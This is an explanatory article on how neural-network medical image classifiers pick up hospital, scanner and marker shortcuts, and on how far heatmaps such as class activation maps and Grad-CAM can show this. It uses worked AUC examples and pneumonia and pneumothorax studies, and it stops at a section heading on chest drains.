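# Heatmaps and the discovery of hospital, scanner and marker shortcuts in medical image classifiers

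## Medical image classifiers, shortcuts and heatmaps

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for one or more diseases. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of images with known diagnoses. A classifier can do very well on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data but worse on images from other hospitals. One recurring reason is that the classifier relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not the disease finding that developers want the classifier to use. The metal marker that a technician places in the frame of an X-ray can be a shortcut, as can the ink or ruler beside a suspicious mole.

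A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an overlay that scores each region of an image by its contribution to a model's prediction. People often credit heatmaps with exposing shortcuts, because a bright patch over a metal marker makes the fault easy to see. How much credit heatmaps deserve depends on what else the researchers knew at the time and on what a bright patch can establish.

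### Training and testing a classifier

Developers start with a collection of images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Specialists assign the labels by viewing the images or, in many of the largest collections, software assigns them by searching the written reports for disease names. The network is a long series of calculations that use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training image, it computes a probability of disease, and a formula called the loss converts the difference between that probability and the label into a penalty. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. This is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nothing in this procedure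 refers to lungs or skin, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that lowers the penalty.

To turn the score into a yes or no, a doctor has to pick a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that score above it, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that score below it. Prevalence is the share of images in a group that carry the disease label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a prevalence of 10%, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It flags 90 X-rays with pneumonia and 180 without, so a third of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 9 correct flags and 198 false ones.

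AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Within a single population, AUC does not depend on prevalence, because adding more healthy patients of the same kind does not change this probability. But prevalence can affect AUC when a test set mixes hospitals.

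Developers hold some images back from training to measure these quantities. An internal test uses new images from the same hospitals or datasets as the training images. A cross-site test, or external validation, uses images from hospitals or datasets not used in training. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse) to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%).

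### Why recognising the hospital pays

Suppose two invented hospitals, North and South, each send 100 chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 90 of the X-rays from North and 10 of those from South, with the rates exaggerated to keep the sums easy. Technicians at North place a square metal marker in the corner of the image, and those at South place a round one.

A model that ignores the lungs and uses only the marker might give every North image a score of 0.9 and every South image 0.1. The 100 ill and 100 healthy patients form 10,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. In 8,100 pairs the ill patient comes from North and the healthy one from South, so the model ranks them correctly. In 100 pairs the hospitals are reversed, so it ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 1,800 pairs both patients come from the same hospital, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUC is therefore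 (8,100 + 900) / 10,000, or 0.90, even though the model cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

A second model uses only the lungs and has a mediocre AUC of 0.75 in any group of patients. A third model combines the two. It sorts images by hospital, then by the lung model's score within each hospital. It ranks the same 8,100 pairs correctly, plus three quarters of the 1,800 that the first model tied, for an AUC of 0.945.

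| Model | Internal test at North and South | Cross-site test at a third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lungs only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Marker, then lungs | 0.945 | 0.75 at best |

The right-hand column assumes that every image at the third hospital gets the same score from the marker. If half of its images resemble North's and half South's, for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, the combined model drops to about 0.63, below the plain lung reader. This drop doesn't show up in the internal test, where the marker and disease are linked as they are in the training images and the plain lung reader ranks last.

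Training also favours recognising the hospital. A network that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives 0.9 at North and 0.1 at South has a loss of 0.33, so recognising the hospital more than halves the loss before the network has learned anything about lungs. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real dataset with a large gap in prevalence.

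The marker and pneumonia are confounded in this example, meaning that they are correlated because a third factor, the hospital, determines both the shape of the marker and the mix of patients. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw this as a causal graph with arrows from the confounder to the disease and to an irrelevant trait, both of which affect the image. A model takes the shortcut when it infers the disease from the trait. Public datasets can have the same structure when their compilers take different classes from different places. In one brain MRI dataset, almost all the images without a tumour come from one source, according to *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026).

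Other shortcuts arise from medical care itself rather than from differences between hospitals. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists several: chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung; ink circles and rulers, which show that a clinician found a mole suspicious; text and calipers on ultrasound images; and motion blur in MRI scans, which can come from the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Although the blur is a real effect of illness, a model that relies on it would miss a Parkinson's patient who lies still.

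Newer networks have not removed the problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital. They chose training images so that 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a chest drain and 75% of patients without it did not. In one test set, the link between drains and pneumothorax held for every patient. In another, it was reversed, so every patient with pneumothorax lacked a drain and every patient without it had one. Over ten training runs, a standard network averaged an AUC of 0.995 on the first set and 0.226 on the second. The second value is far below 0.5 because, in about 77% of pairs, the network scored the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above the patient with pneumothorax and no drain.

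Two foundation models did better overall, but one was still overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about patients without them. Kina and Petersen deliberately created the correlation and tested on only 100 images, so their results show how much models with ordinary training will rely on a strong shortcut when one is available. The results can't be used to estimate how many products in clinics do the same.

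### How heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap is a plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the network's score for a class c, written S_c(I) for an image I. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to any particular image a straight-line approximation holds:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the derivative of the score with respect to the image, and b is a constant. The derivative has one entry per pixel, or three in a colour image. The heatmap value of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w, or the largest of the three absolute values in a colour image. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

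A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map therefore measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to it. If the score were 3x₁ + x₂, with the first pixel black (x₁ = 0) and the second bright (x₂ = 5), the gradient map would give the first pixel the higher value, although the entire score comes from the second. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that gradient maps also tend to be noisy.

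Class activation maps work on a later stage of the computation. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the results, and shrinks the grid along the way. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In a common design the network averages each feature map into a single number and then takes a weighted sum of those averages to get the class score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that the order of these two sums does not matter. Taking the weighted sum first, position by position, gives a map:

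M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u,v)

In this formula, c is the class, for instance pneumonia, and (u,v) is a position on the coarse grid. A_k(u,v) is the value of feature map k at that position, and w_kc is the weight connecting feature map k to class c. The sum runs over all feature maps. The average of M_c over the grid equals the class score, apart from a constant that the network adds at the end.

A grid of four cells and three feature maps is enough to work out a heatmap by hand. Suppose feature map 1 responds to haze in the lung and has weight 1, feature map 2 responds to metal and has weight 2, and feature map 3 responds to clear lung and has weight −1.

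| Cell | A_1 (haze) | A_2 (metal) | A_3 (clear lung) | M_c = A_1 + 2A_2 − A_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which matches the average of the last column. The top-left cell, which contains the marker, dominates the map. Software then enlarges the four-cell map to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

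Class activation maps require a network that ends with an average and a weighted sum, so developers had to modify and retrain networks that lacked this ending. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the restriction. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each position of each feature map, averages the gradients within each map, and uses that average as the map's weight in place of w_kc. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. In a network with the average-and-sum ending, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map and proportional to w_kc, so Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the class activation map.

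Because Grad-CAM drops the negative part, its map can hide shortcuts that lower the score. In the worked example, the bottom-left cell lowers the score, so it would vanish from the map. South's round marker also lowers the pneumonia score, so a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia could leave it dark even if it drove the prediction.

Two other methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It greys out random combinations of small image patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a weighted sum that gives each patch an importance. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each feature adds over every order in which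 the features could join. Expected Gradients is one way to estimate these values for a neural network.

Class activation maps and Grad-CAM both rely on a coarse grid. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 network on chest X-rays. The network reduces an image of 320 by 320 pixels to a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A marker 15 pixels across would fill less than a quarter of that square, and the rest might contain part of a shoulder or the edge of the film. Stretching the grid to full size then blurs each cell's value into neighbouring squares. The blur is somewhat worse because each cell of the last layer also draws on pixels from well outside its own square. Readers can therefore attribute a bright corner of the overlay to the marker or to the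 image border, depending on which they already suspect.

Zhou and colleagues located everyday objects in photographs less accurately with a coarser grid. Their standard GoogLeNet network, which had a 7 by 7 grid, failed to place a correct box around the right object in any of its five best guesses for 49.3% of images. A version with some layers removed and a 14 by 14 grid reduced that to 43.0%, although it was slightly worse at naming the objects.

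A finer grid does not help with cues that affect the whole image, such as differences between hospitals in contrast, sharpening and file compression. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No single patch explains the label, because every patch is sepia. A heatmap shows where a cue is, so it is much better suited to finding markers, tubes and rulers than scanner settings.

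### Decodable, highlighted or relied on

Three claims about a cue are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

A cue is decodable if a model can extract it from the image. Researchers test this by training a network to predict the cue, such as the hospital, and measuring how often it is right. Networks can learn to predict even a patient's sex or race from chest X-rays. But a decodable cue doesn't necessarily affect the diagnosis, because the network that predicts the cue is often separate from the one that makes the diagnosis, and even when the two share most of their layers, the diagnosis may not use that information. Phuntsho and colleagues also distinguish between encoding a cue and relying on it. Similarly, a network can extract signs of a disease that its final score doesn't reflect well. When Kina and Petersen rescaled their network's scores separately for patients with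 and without drains, the AUC on the reversed test set rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had already extracted signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had outweighed them in the final score.

A heatmap highlights a cue when high values fall on it. In a class activation map, these values show exactly which cells raise the score, because the score is the average of all the cells. The map doesn't show which object inside a cell produced its value, or what the score would have been without that object.

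The diagnosis depends on a cue if changing the cue changes the prediction while the rest of the image stays fixed. An image-editing test checks this directly by adding, removing or swapping the cue. In the worked example, erasing the marker would set feature map 2 to zero and cut the score from 2.5 to 0.5. Real edits are harder to interpret. If the score barely changes, the network probably isn't relying on the marker, but it may still recognise the hospital by the contrast of its images. A large change may come from the edit itself, because a blacked-out corner can look unlike anything in the training data. Pasting in a real marker from another image reduces this risk. Where editing is impractical, researchers can break the link between cue and label in the test set, as Kina and Petersen did, or compare images of the same tissue from different scanners.

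### Four questions for each case

The history of any reported shortcut comes down to four questions.

1. What first raised suspicion? It may have been a heatmap. It may also have been a poor result at another hospital, a score too good to believe, or someone looking through the images.

2. What did the heatmap add? A map can point to a cue that nobody had considered, or it can illustrate one that the researchers had already named. Authors also choose which maps to print, and one striking overlay gives no idea of how many images show the same pattern.

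3. What did a cross-site test show? A fall in AUC reveals that something did not transfer, without naming it; sicker patients or different labelling rules can lower AUC with no shortcut involved. Nor does a steady AUC clear the model. Doctors everywhere put drains in collapsed lungs, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model exploiting such common practice may transfer well and still be of little clinical use.

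4. Did changing the cue confirm that the model relied on it? Without an image-editing test or a close substitute, a bright patch over a marker remains a hypothesis about the model, however plausible it looks.

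## Hospital identity in pneumonia models

In 2018 Zech and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of whether neural networks that read X-rays work equally well at hospitals that supplied no training images. They studied pneumonia, a common and serious diagnosis, by rebuilding CheXNet, a detector that another group had tested only on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They combined the NIH images with others from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, for a total of 158,323 frontal chest X-rays.

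| Source | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. This explains some of the gap in pneumonia prevalence, and differences in labelling probably explain some of the rest.

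The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All three used the DenseNet-121 design and started from weights learned on everyday photographs. The team assigned 70% of NIH and Mount Sinai patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing, so no patient appeared in more than one group. For the pneumonia networks, the team used Indiana images only in the final test.

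### AUC at each hospital

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

AUC fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between a network's internal test and its test at a hospital absent from its training data. The NIH network dropped from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and the pooled network from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also scored slightly lower at Indiana, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

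The pooled network's drop in performance at Indiana would mean many more false positives in a clinic. For each test set, the team picked the threshold that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the network had a specificity of 0.706 on the mixed internal test and 0.230 at Indiana, where it would have flagged 38 of the 39 patients with pneumonia and about 2,900 of the 3,768 without it.

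The pooled network had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana (0.815), which was also higher than its AUC within NIH or within Mount Sinai, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that it was bad at reading lungs from a new hospital. Within each hospital, it was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone (0.733 against 0.750 at NIH, and 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai). But when the team mixed the two hospitals' test images, its AUC rose to 0.931, far above both within-hospital values, and this rise needs explaining.

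### Ranking patients by hospital alone

Part of the explanation is that the hospital alone helps predict whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Suppose a model ignores the image and scores every Mount Sinai patient higher than every NIH patient. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia at these two sites, or 91.5%. NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 without it, or 79.9%. Multiplying the hospitals' shares of each group gives the proportion of each hospital combination among all possible pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without.

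| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Correct |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

If ties count as half, the AUC is 0.731 + 0.252 / 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues added the same calculation after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and got 0.861 (95% confidence interval 0.855 to 0.866). Their figure is slightly higher because they used only the test images, and pneumonia was a little more common in Mount Sinai's test images than in its full collection.

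Suppose a model sorts patients by hospital, then ranks those within each hospital as well as the pooled network did. The pairs that were tied now contribute 0.184 × 0.805 and 0.068 × 0.733, and the total is 0.929, almost the same as the pooled network's 0.931. To reach 0.931, the network must have correctly ranked roughly 98% or more of the pairs in which the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH.

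That doesn't yet prove that the pooled network used the hospital as a cue. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.862 on the mixed test, well above its 0.802 at Mount Sinai, yet it had never seen an NIH image and so could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer there. A likely reason for its higher AUC on the mixed test is that Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so even a model that used only the lungs would tend to give them higher pneumonia scores. Some of the pooled network's advantage could have the same cause.

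### Changing the link between hospital and pneumonia

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues built five new collections of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. They kept pneumonia prevalence at 5% overall and equal between men and women, but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. They then trained a new network on each collection. The column for hospital alone in the table below repeats the pair calculation for each collection and is not from the study.

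| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced collection, knowing the hospital does not help predict pneumonia, and the network trained on it performed about equally well on the internal test and at Indiana (P = 0.88). The networks trained on the four skewed collections all scored higher than that network on the internal test, but they scored significantly lower at Indiana than on the internal test.

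The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, which is good evidence that the networks relied on the hospital. Moving the pneumonia cases to NIH raised it from 0.739 to 0.849. If Mount Sinai's sicker patients were the whole explanation, that change should have lowered the AUC, because many of the patients without pneumonia would then have come from the hospital with worse-looking lungs. A network that learns which hospital has more pneumonia in its training data, and raises its scores for that hospital, would have a higher internal AUC in both cases.

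Sicker patients may still explain part of the pattern. Predicting from the hospital alone scores 0.76 in both of the most skewed collections, but the network scored higher when the cases came from Mount Sinai (0.899) than when they came from NIH (0.849).

It is less certain that learning the hospital made the networks worse at reading lungs. The Indiana AUC fell from 0.732 in the balanced collection to 0.641 in the one most skewed towards Mount Sinai, perhaps because the network learned less about lungs when the hospital was easier to use. But the confidence intervals (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap, and Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by 0.026.

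The three sources also defined pneumonia differently. Curators labelled the Indiana reports by hand, while two software systems labelled the NIH and Mount Sinai reports. The Mount Sinai system counted a report as positive if the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), includes a check of this system against 122 hand-labelled reports. The system found 34 of the 41 reports with pneumonia and wrongly marked 7 of the other 81 as positive.

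Different definitions could therefore explain some of the drop between NIH and Mount Sinai. But they don't explain the results of the engineered collections well, because all five used the same labels and the gap at Indiana appeared only when the hospitals differed in prevalence.

Performance can also drop sharply between datasets that share labelling software. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert use the same program to extract labels from reports. A DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR averaged an AUC of 0.879 across six labels on its own test images and 0.501 on CheXpert, no better than guessing. Some other pairs transferred well. A ResNet-101 trained on NIH images scored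 0.913 internally and 0.895 on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network design, but these tests don't identify which differences between the datasets caused it.

### The heatmap of the metal token

The best-known heatmap from the 2018 study shows a chest X-ray with a bright patch over the metal token in the corner that marks the patient's left or right side. After the cross-site tests, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. The heatmap came from that network, not from any of the pneumonia networks.

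The hospital network was extremely accurate. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). To find out which parts of the image it used, the team computed class activation maps on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell (i,j) has a score Y for each hospital, and the team converted these scores into a probability for NIH:

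P(NIH) = e^(Y_NIH) / (e^(Y_NIH) + e^(Y_Mount Sinai) + e^(Y_Indiana))

They did this for 100 NIH X-rays and counted the cells in which the probability was at least 95%. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells met this threshold, with a range of 21 to 49. The corners contributed most, but most of the image contained enough information to identify NIH.

The heatmaps of individual X-rays give a different impression because the team calculated them differently. For each cell, they took Y_NIH − Y_Mount Sinai − Y_Indiana, then subtracted the average over the whole image. They said this subtraction was needed to make the most influential features stand out when so many cells favoured NIH.

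Subtracting the average can hide evidence that is spread across the image. Suppose the cell with the token has a score of 10 for NIH, the other 48 cells each have a score of 4, and all scores for the other two hospitals are zero. Each of the 48 cells gives NIH a probability of 96%. The average over the image is about 4.1, so subtracting it leaves 5.9 in the token's cell and −0.1 in every other cell. The overlay would show one bright spot on a dark image, although any one of the dark cells would be enough to identify the hospital.

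So the network could probably identify the hospital from the token alone, but it didn't need the token. Zech and colleagues also concluded this, and suggested that networks could use subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images. The cell count is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because a token in the corner could also affect neighbouring cells.

A more direct check is to remove the tokens and see whether a network can still identify the source. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, did this with 100,000 X-rays from each of four collections: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They converted all the images to the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs, and placed black patches over the top two corners, where markers usually appear. A ResNet-50 trained on these images identified the right collection 99.28%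 of the time, against 25% for guessing. With everything except the heart, the lungs and nearby vessels blacked out, accuracy was 98.96%. It was still about 88.6% when the images showed only thin white outlines of the organs. The outlines contain no markers or scanner texture, so differences in patients' bodies or positioning may have helped.

Dack and Dai also drew heatmaps for these networks, which had been trained to identify which dataset an image came from, not to find disease. On the cropped images and the images of heart and lung tissue, the bright areas fell on the lungs and heart. The same maps from a pneumonia detector would have looked reassuring, since a radiologist would look in the same places. A heatmap centred on the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a network is using signs of disease.

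As the picture of the metal token spread, the distinction between the network trained to detect pneumonia and the one trained to name hospitals became less clear. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, an influential overview by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), described a pneumonia classifier that had unexpectedly learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, for example by detecting a metal token, and that made reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia. The near-perfect accuracy, however, was that of the network deliberately trained to name hospitals. The pneumonia network trained on pooled data had also learned a fair amount about pneumonia, since it achieved 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.815 at Indiana, where knowing the hospital could not help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph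 Diagnosis* (2021) likewise includes a figure of hospital tokens, captioned as typical examples of shortcut learning.

The original paper was more cautious. It states in the caption that models "can leverage" such features when they are correlated with disease, and it notes in the discussion that methods for finding what drives a prediction, including heatmaps, "remain inexact". The heatmap gave the team a concrete example of a cue that differs between hospitals. The cross-site tests had already shown that something was wrong, and the engineered collections provided the evidence that pneumonia networks relied on the hospital.

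### Recognising a hospital and using it

The accuracy of the hospital network shows that a hospital can be identified from an X-ray. The same is true of many kinds of medical image, including ones with no markers. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), linear classifiers used the features that foundation models extract from pictures of blood cells to identify which of four scanners had taken each picture, with 99.0% to 100% accuracy. The test used equal numbers of each type of white blood cell from every scanner, so the classifiers couldn't infer the scanner from the mix of cells.

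Removing more information about the hospital doesn't always improve diagnosis. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested this with microscope slides of stomach tissue. Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides' features reduced a hospital classifier's accuracy from 0.910 to 0.709. Always guessing the most common hospital would score 0.52. A stronger correction reduced the accuracy to below 0.6 but did not further improve diagnosis. The paper concludes that the information the stronger correction removed identified the hospital but was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Phuntsho and colleagues describe a similar result for UNI, a foundation model for microscope slides. A correction reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

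If the AUC for disease falls after such a correction, the cause can be hard to establish. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that scanner and hospital can correlate with disease severity as well as with irrelevant artifacts, so a correction may remove useful information along with the shortcut. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) addresses the same problem for demographic information in models of retinal images. It erases that information and uses matched patients to help judge whether any lost accuracy came from a shortcut or from biology linked to both the demographic trait and the disease.

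Phuntsho and colleagues cite the 2018 chest X-ray study as an example of performance that depends on the hospital. However, they consider breaking the link between a cue and the label to be stronger evidence that a model relies on the cue than a drop in performance at a new hospital. The experiment with the engineered collections comes close to such a test, because it varied the link in the training data and the networks' behaviour changed with it. But the cue in that experiment was the hospital as a whole, and the token was only one of many features that could reveal it.

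Later work found signs of the same reliance in other collections, without artificially changing how common the disease was at each hospital. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks for nine different labels on one or two of the four public collections that Dack and Dai later used. They judged each network by its lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each of two hospitals. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital.

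Compton and colleagues checked whether the networks were using the hospital by splitting the test patients according to whether that shortcut would give the right answer. If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that uses only the hospital will be right about ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong about the rest. Use of the hospital should therefore raise accuracy in the first set and lower it in the second, whereas better use of the lungs shouldn't lower it in either. Accuracy rose in the first set and fell in the second in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which the worst-group accuracy had fallen.

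The 2018 study used one network to detect pneumonia and another to identify the hospital. Compton and colleagues instead examined the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, and found that these features often separated hospitals perfectly, including hospitals absent from training. Adding a second hospital to the training data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often reduced it for pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both conditions differed between hospitals. They suggest that networks rely less on the hospital as a cue for an enlarged heart because it is easier to see.

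One remedy is to discard images until every hospital has the same disease prevalence, as in the balanced collection of 2018. Compton and colleagues found that this often helped, but that some networks trained on balanced data did worse than networks trained on data from a single hospital.

None of these experiments measured how much the metal token itself affects a pneumonia score. That would require editing the images, which Zech and colleagues did not try. Researchers studying COVID-19 detectors later swapped markers between images.

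## Portable scanners, chest drains and hip-fracture scanners

The metal token is a potential shortcut because it identifies a hospital. Other cues show how staff cared for a patient. Technicians bring portable scanners to the bedside of patients too ill to travel. These scanners and chest drains both leave traces in the X-ray, and both are linked to disease in most hospitals. Researchers have found such cues by drawing heatmaps, looking through images and checking hospital records.

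### Heatmaps of the word PORTABLE

John Zech, first author of the three-hospital pneumonia study, published heatmaps in a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* Unlike the heatmap of the metal token, these came from a network trained to detect disease, using NIH X-rays.

Zech used class activation maps on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. He converted each cell's score into a probability of disease and compared that with the disease's prevalence in the whole dataset:

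heatmap value = ln(p_subregion / p_baseline)

Pneumonia had a baseline of 1.2%, so a cell with a probability of 2.4% gets a value of ln 2, or 0.69, and a cell with 0.6% gets −0.69. For a rare disease, ln p is close to the network's raw score, which is an average over the cells, so the average of the 49 values is roughly the same log-ratio for the whole image. A few high values at the edge of the film can therefore outweigh negative values over the lungs.

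In the first map, of a patient with an enlarged heart, the heart had high values, as it should, but so did the edges of the image, the word PORTABLE and the letter L that marked the patient's left side. In a second patient with an enlarged heart, the heart again raised the score, but the area around the side marker lowered it. Zech suggested that this image, a regular X-ray, might have come from a lower-risk setting, such as an outpatient office. Grad-CAM would have hidden the marker area's effect because it sets negative values to zero.

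The pneumonia maps were more worrying. The network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put it at the 97.5th percentile of the dataset. The signs of possible pneumonia were mainly in the lower right lung, but the map was negative over two of the most suspicious areas there. Its strongest positive values were along the lower edges of the image. Another X-ray had a probability of 2.4%, at the 88th percentile. Its map was strongly negative over the abnormality in the upper right lung and positive over the word PORTABLE, the laterality markers and parts of the border.

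These heatmaps were useful because they pointed to a specific cue that could not have been identified from the cross-site results, but they didn't establish that the network relied on it. The NIH dataset does not record which X-rays are portable, so Zech could not measure how strongly portable scans were associated with each disease. Covering the word and rerunning the network would not have required that information, but the post includes no such test. It also shows only a handful of patients, too few to tell how common the pattern was.

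The bright edges are harder to interpret than the word. Zech suggested that the framing might indicate which scanner or scan protocol was used. A particular scanner could be linked to pneumonia because it serves a part of the hospital with sicker patients, or because the radiologist who reads its images is quicker to suspect pneumonia. The heatmap can't show which of these explanations is right.

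### Ward and emergency-department scanners

Mount Sinai's records did show whether an X-ray was portable for 39,574 images, of which 31,838 were. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set.

The team learned why only by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with an inverted greyscale, so air looked white instead of black. These images also had distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. A heatmap might have highlighted the text, but it would have been much less useful for finding the inversion, which changes the whole image.

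Pneumonia was more common in the ward patients than in the emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia model could do slightly better by recognising the department. About 93% of the portable X-rays with a recorded department came from the wards, so ranking every ward patient above every emergency patient gives an AUC of only about 0.51. Even with equal numbers from the two departments, the AUC would be about 0.54.

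The perfect score therefore shows that the department can be identified from the image, and that training a model at a single hospital does not remove differences between scanners. The team did not test whether the pneumonia networks used the department, so the score is not evidence that they did. The department would be a more useful shortcut where scanners serve more dissimilar patients, such as those in intensive care and those attending outpatient clinics.

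### Chest drains in pneumothorax images

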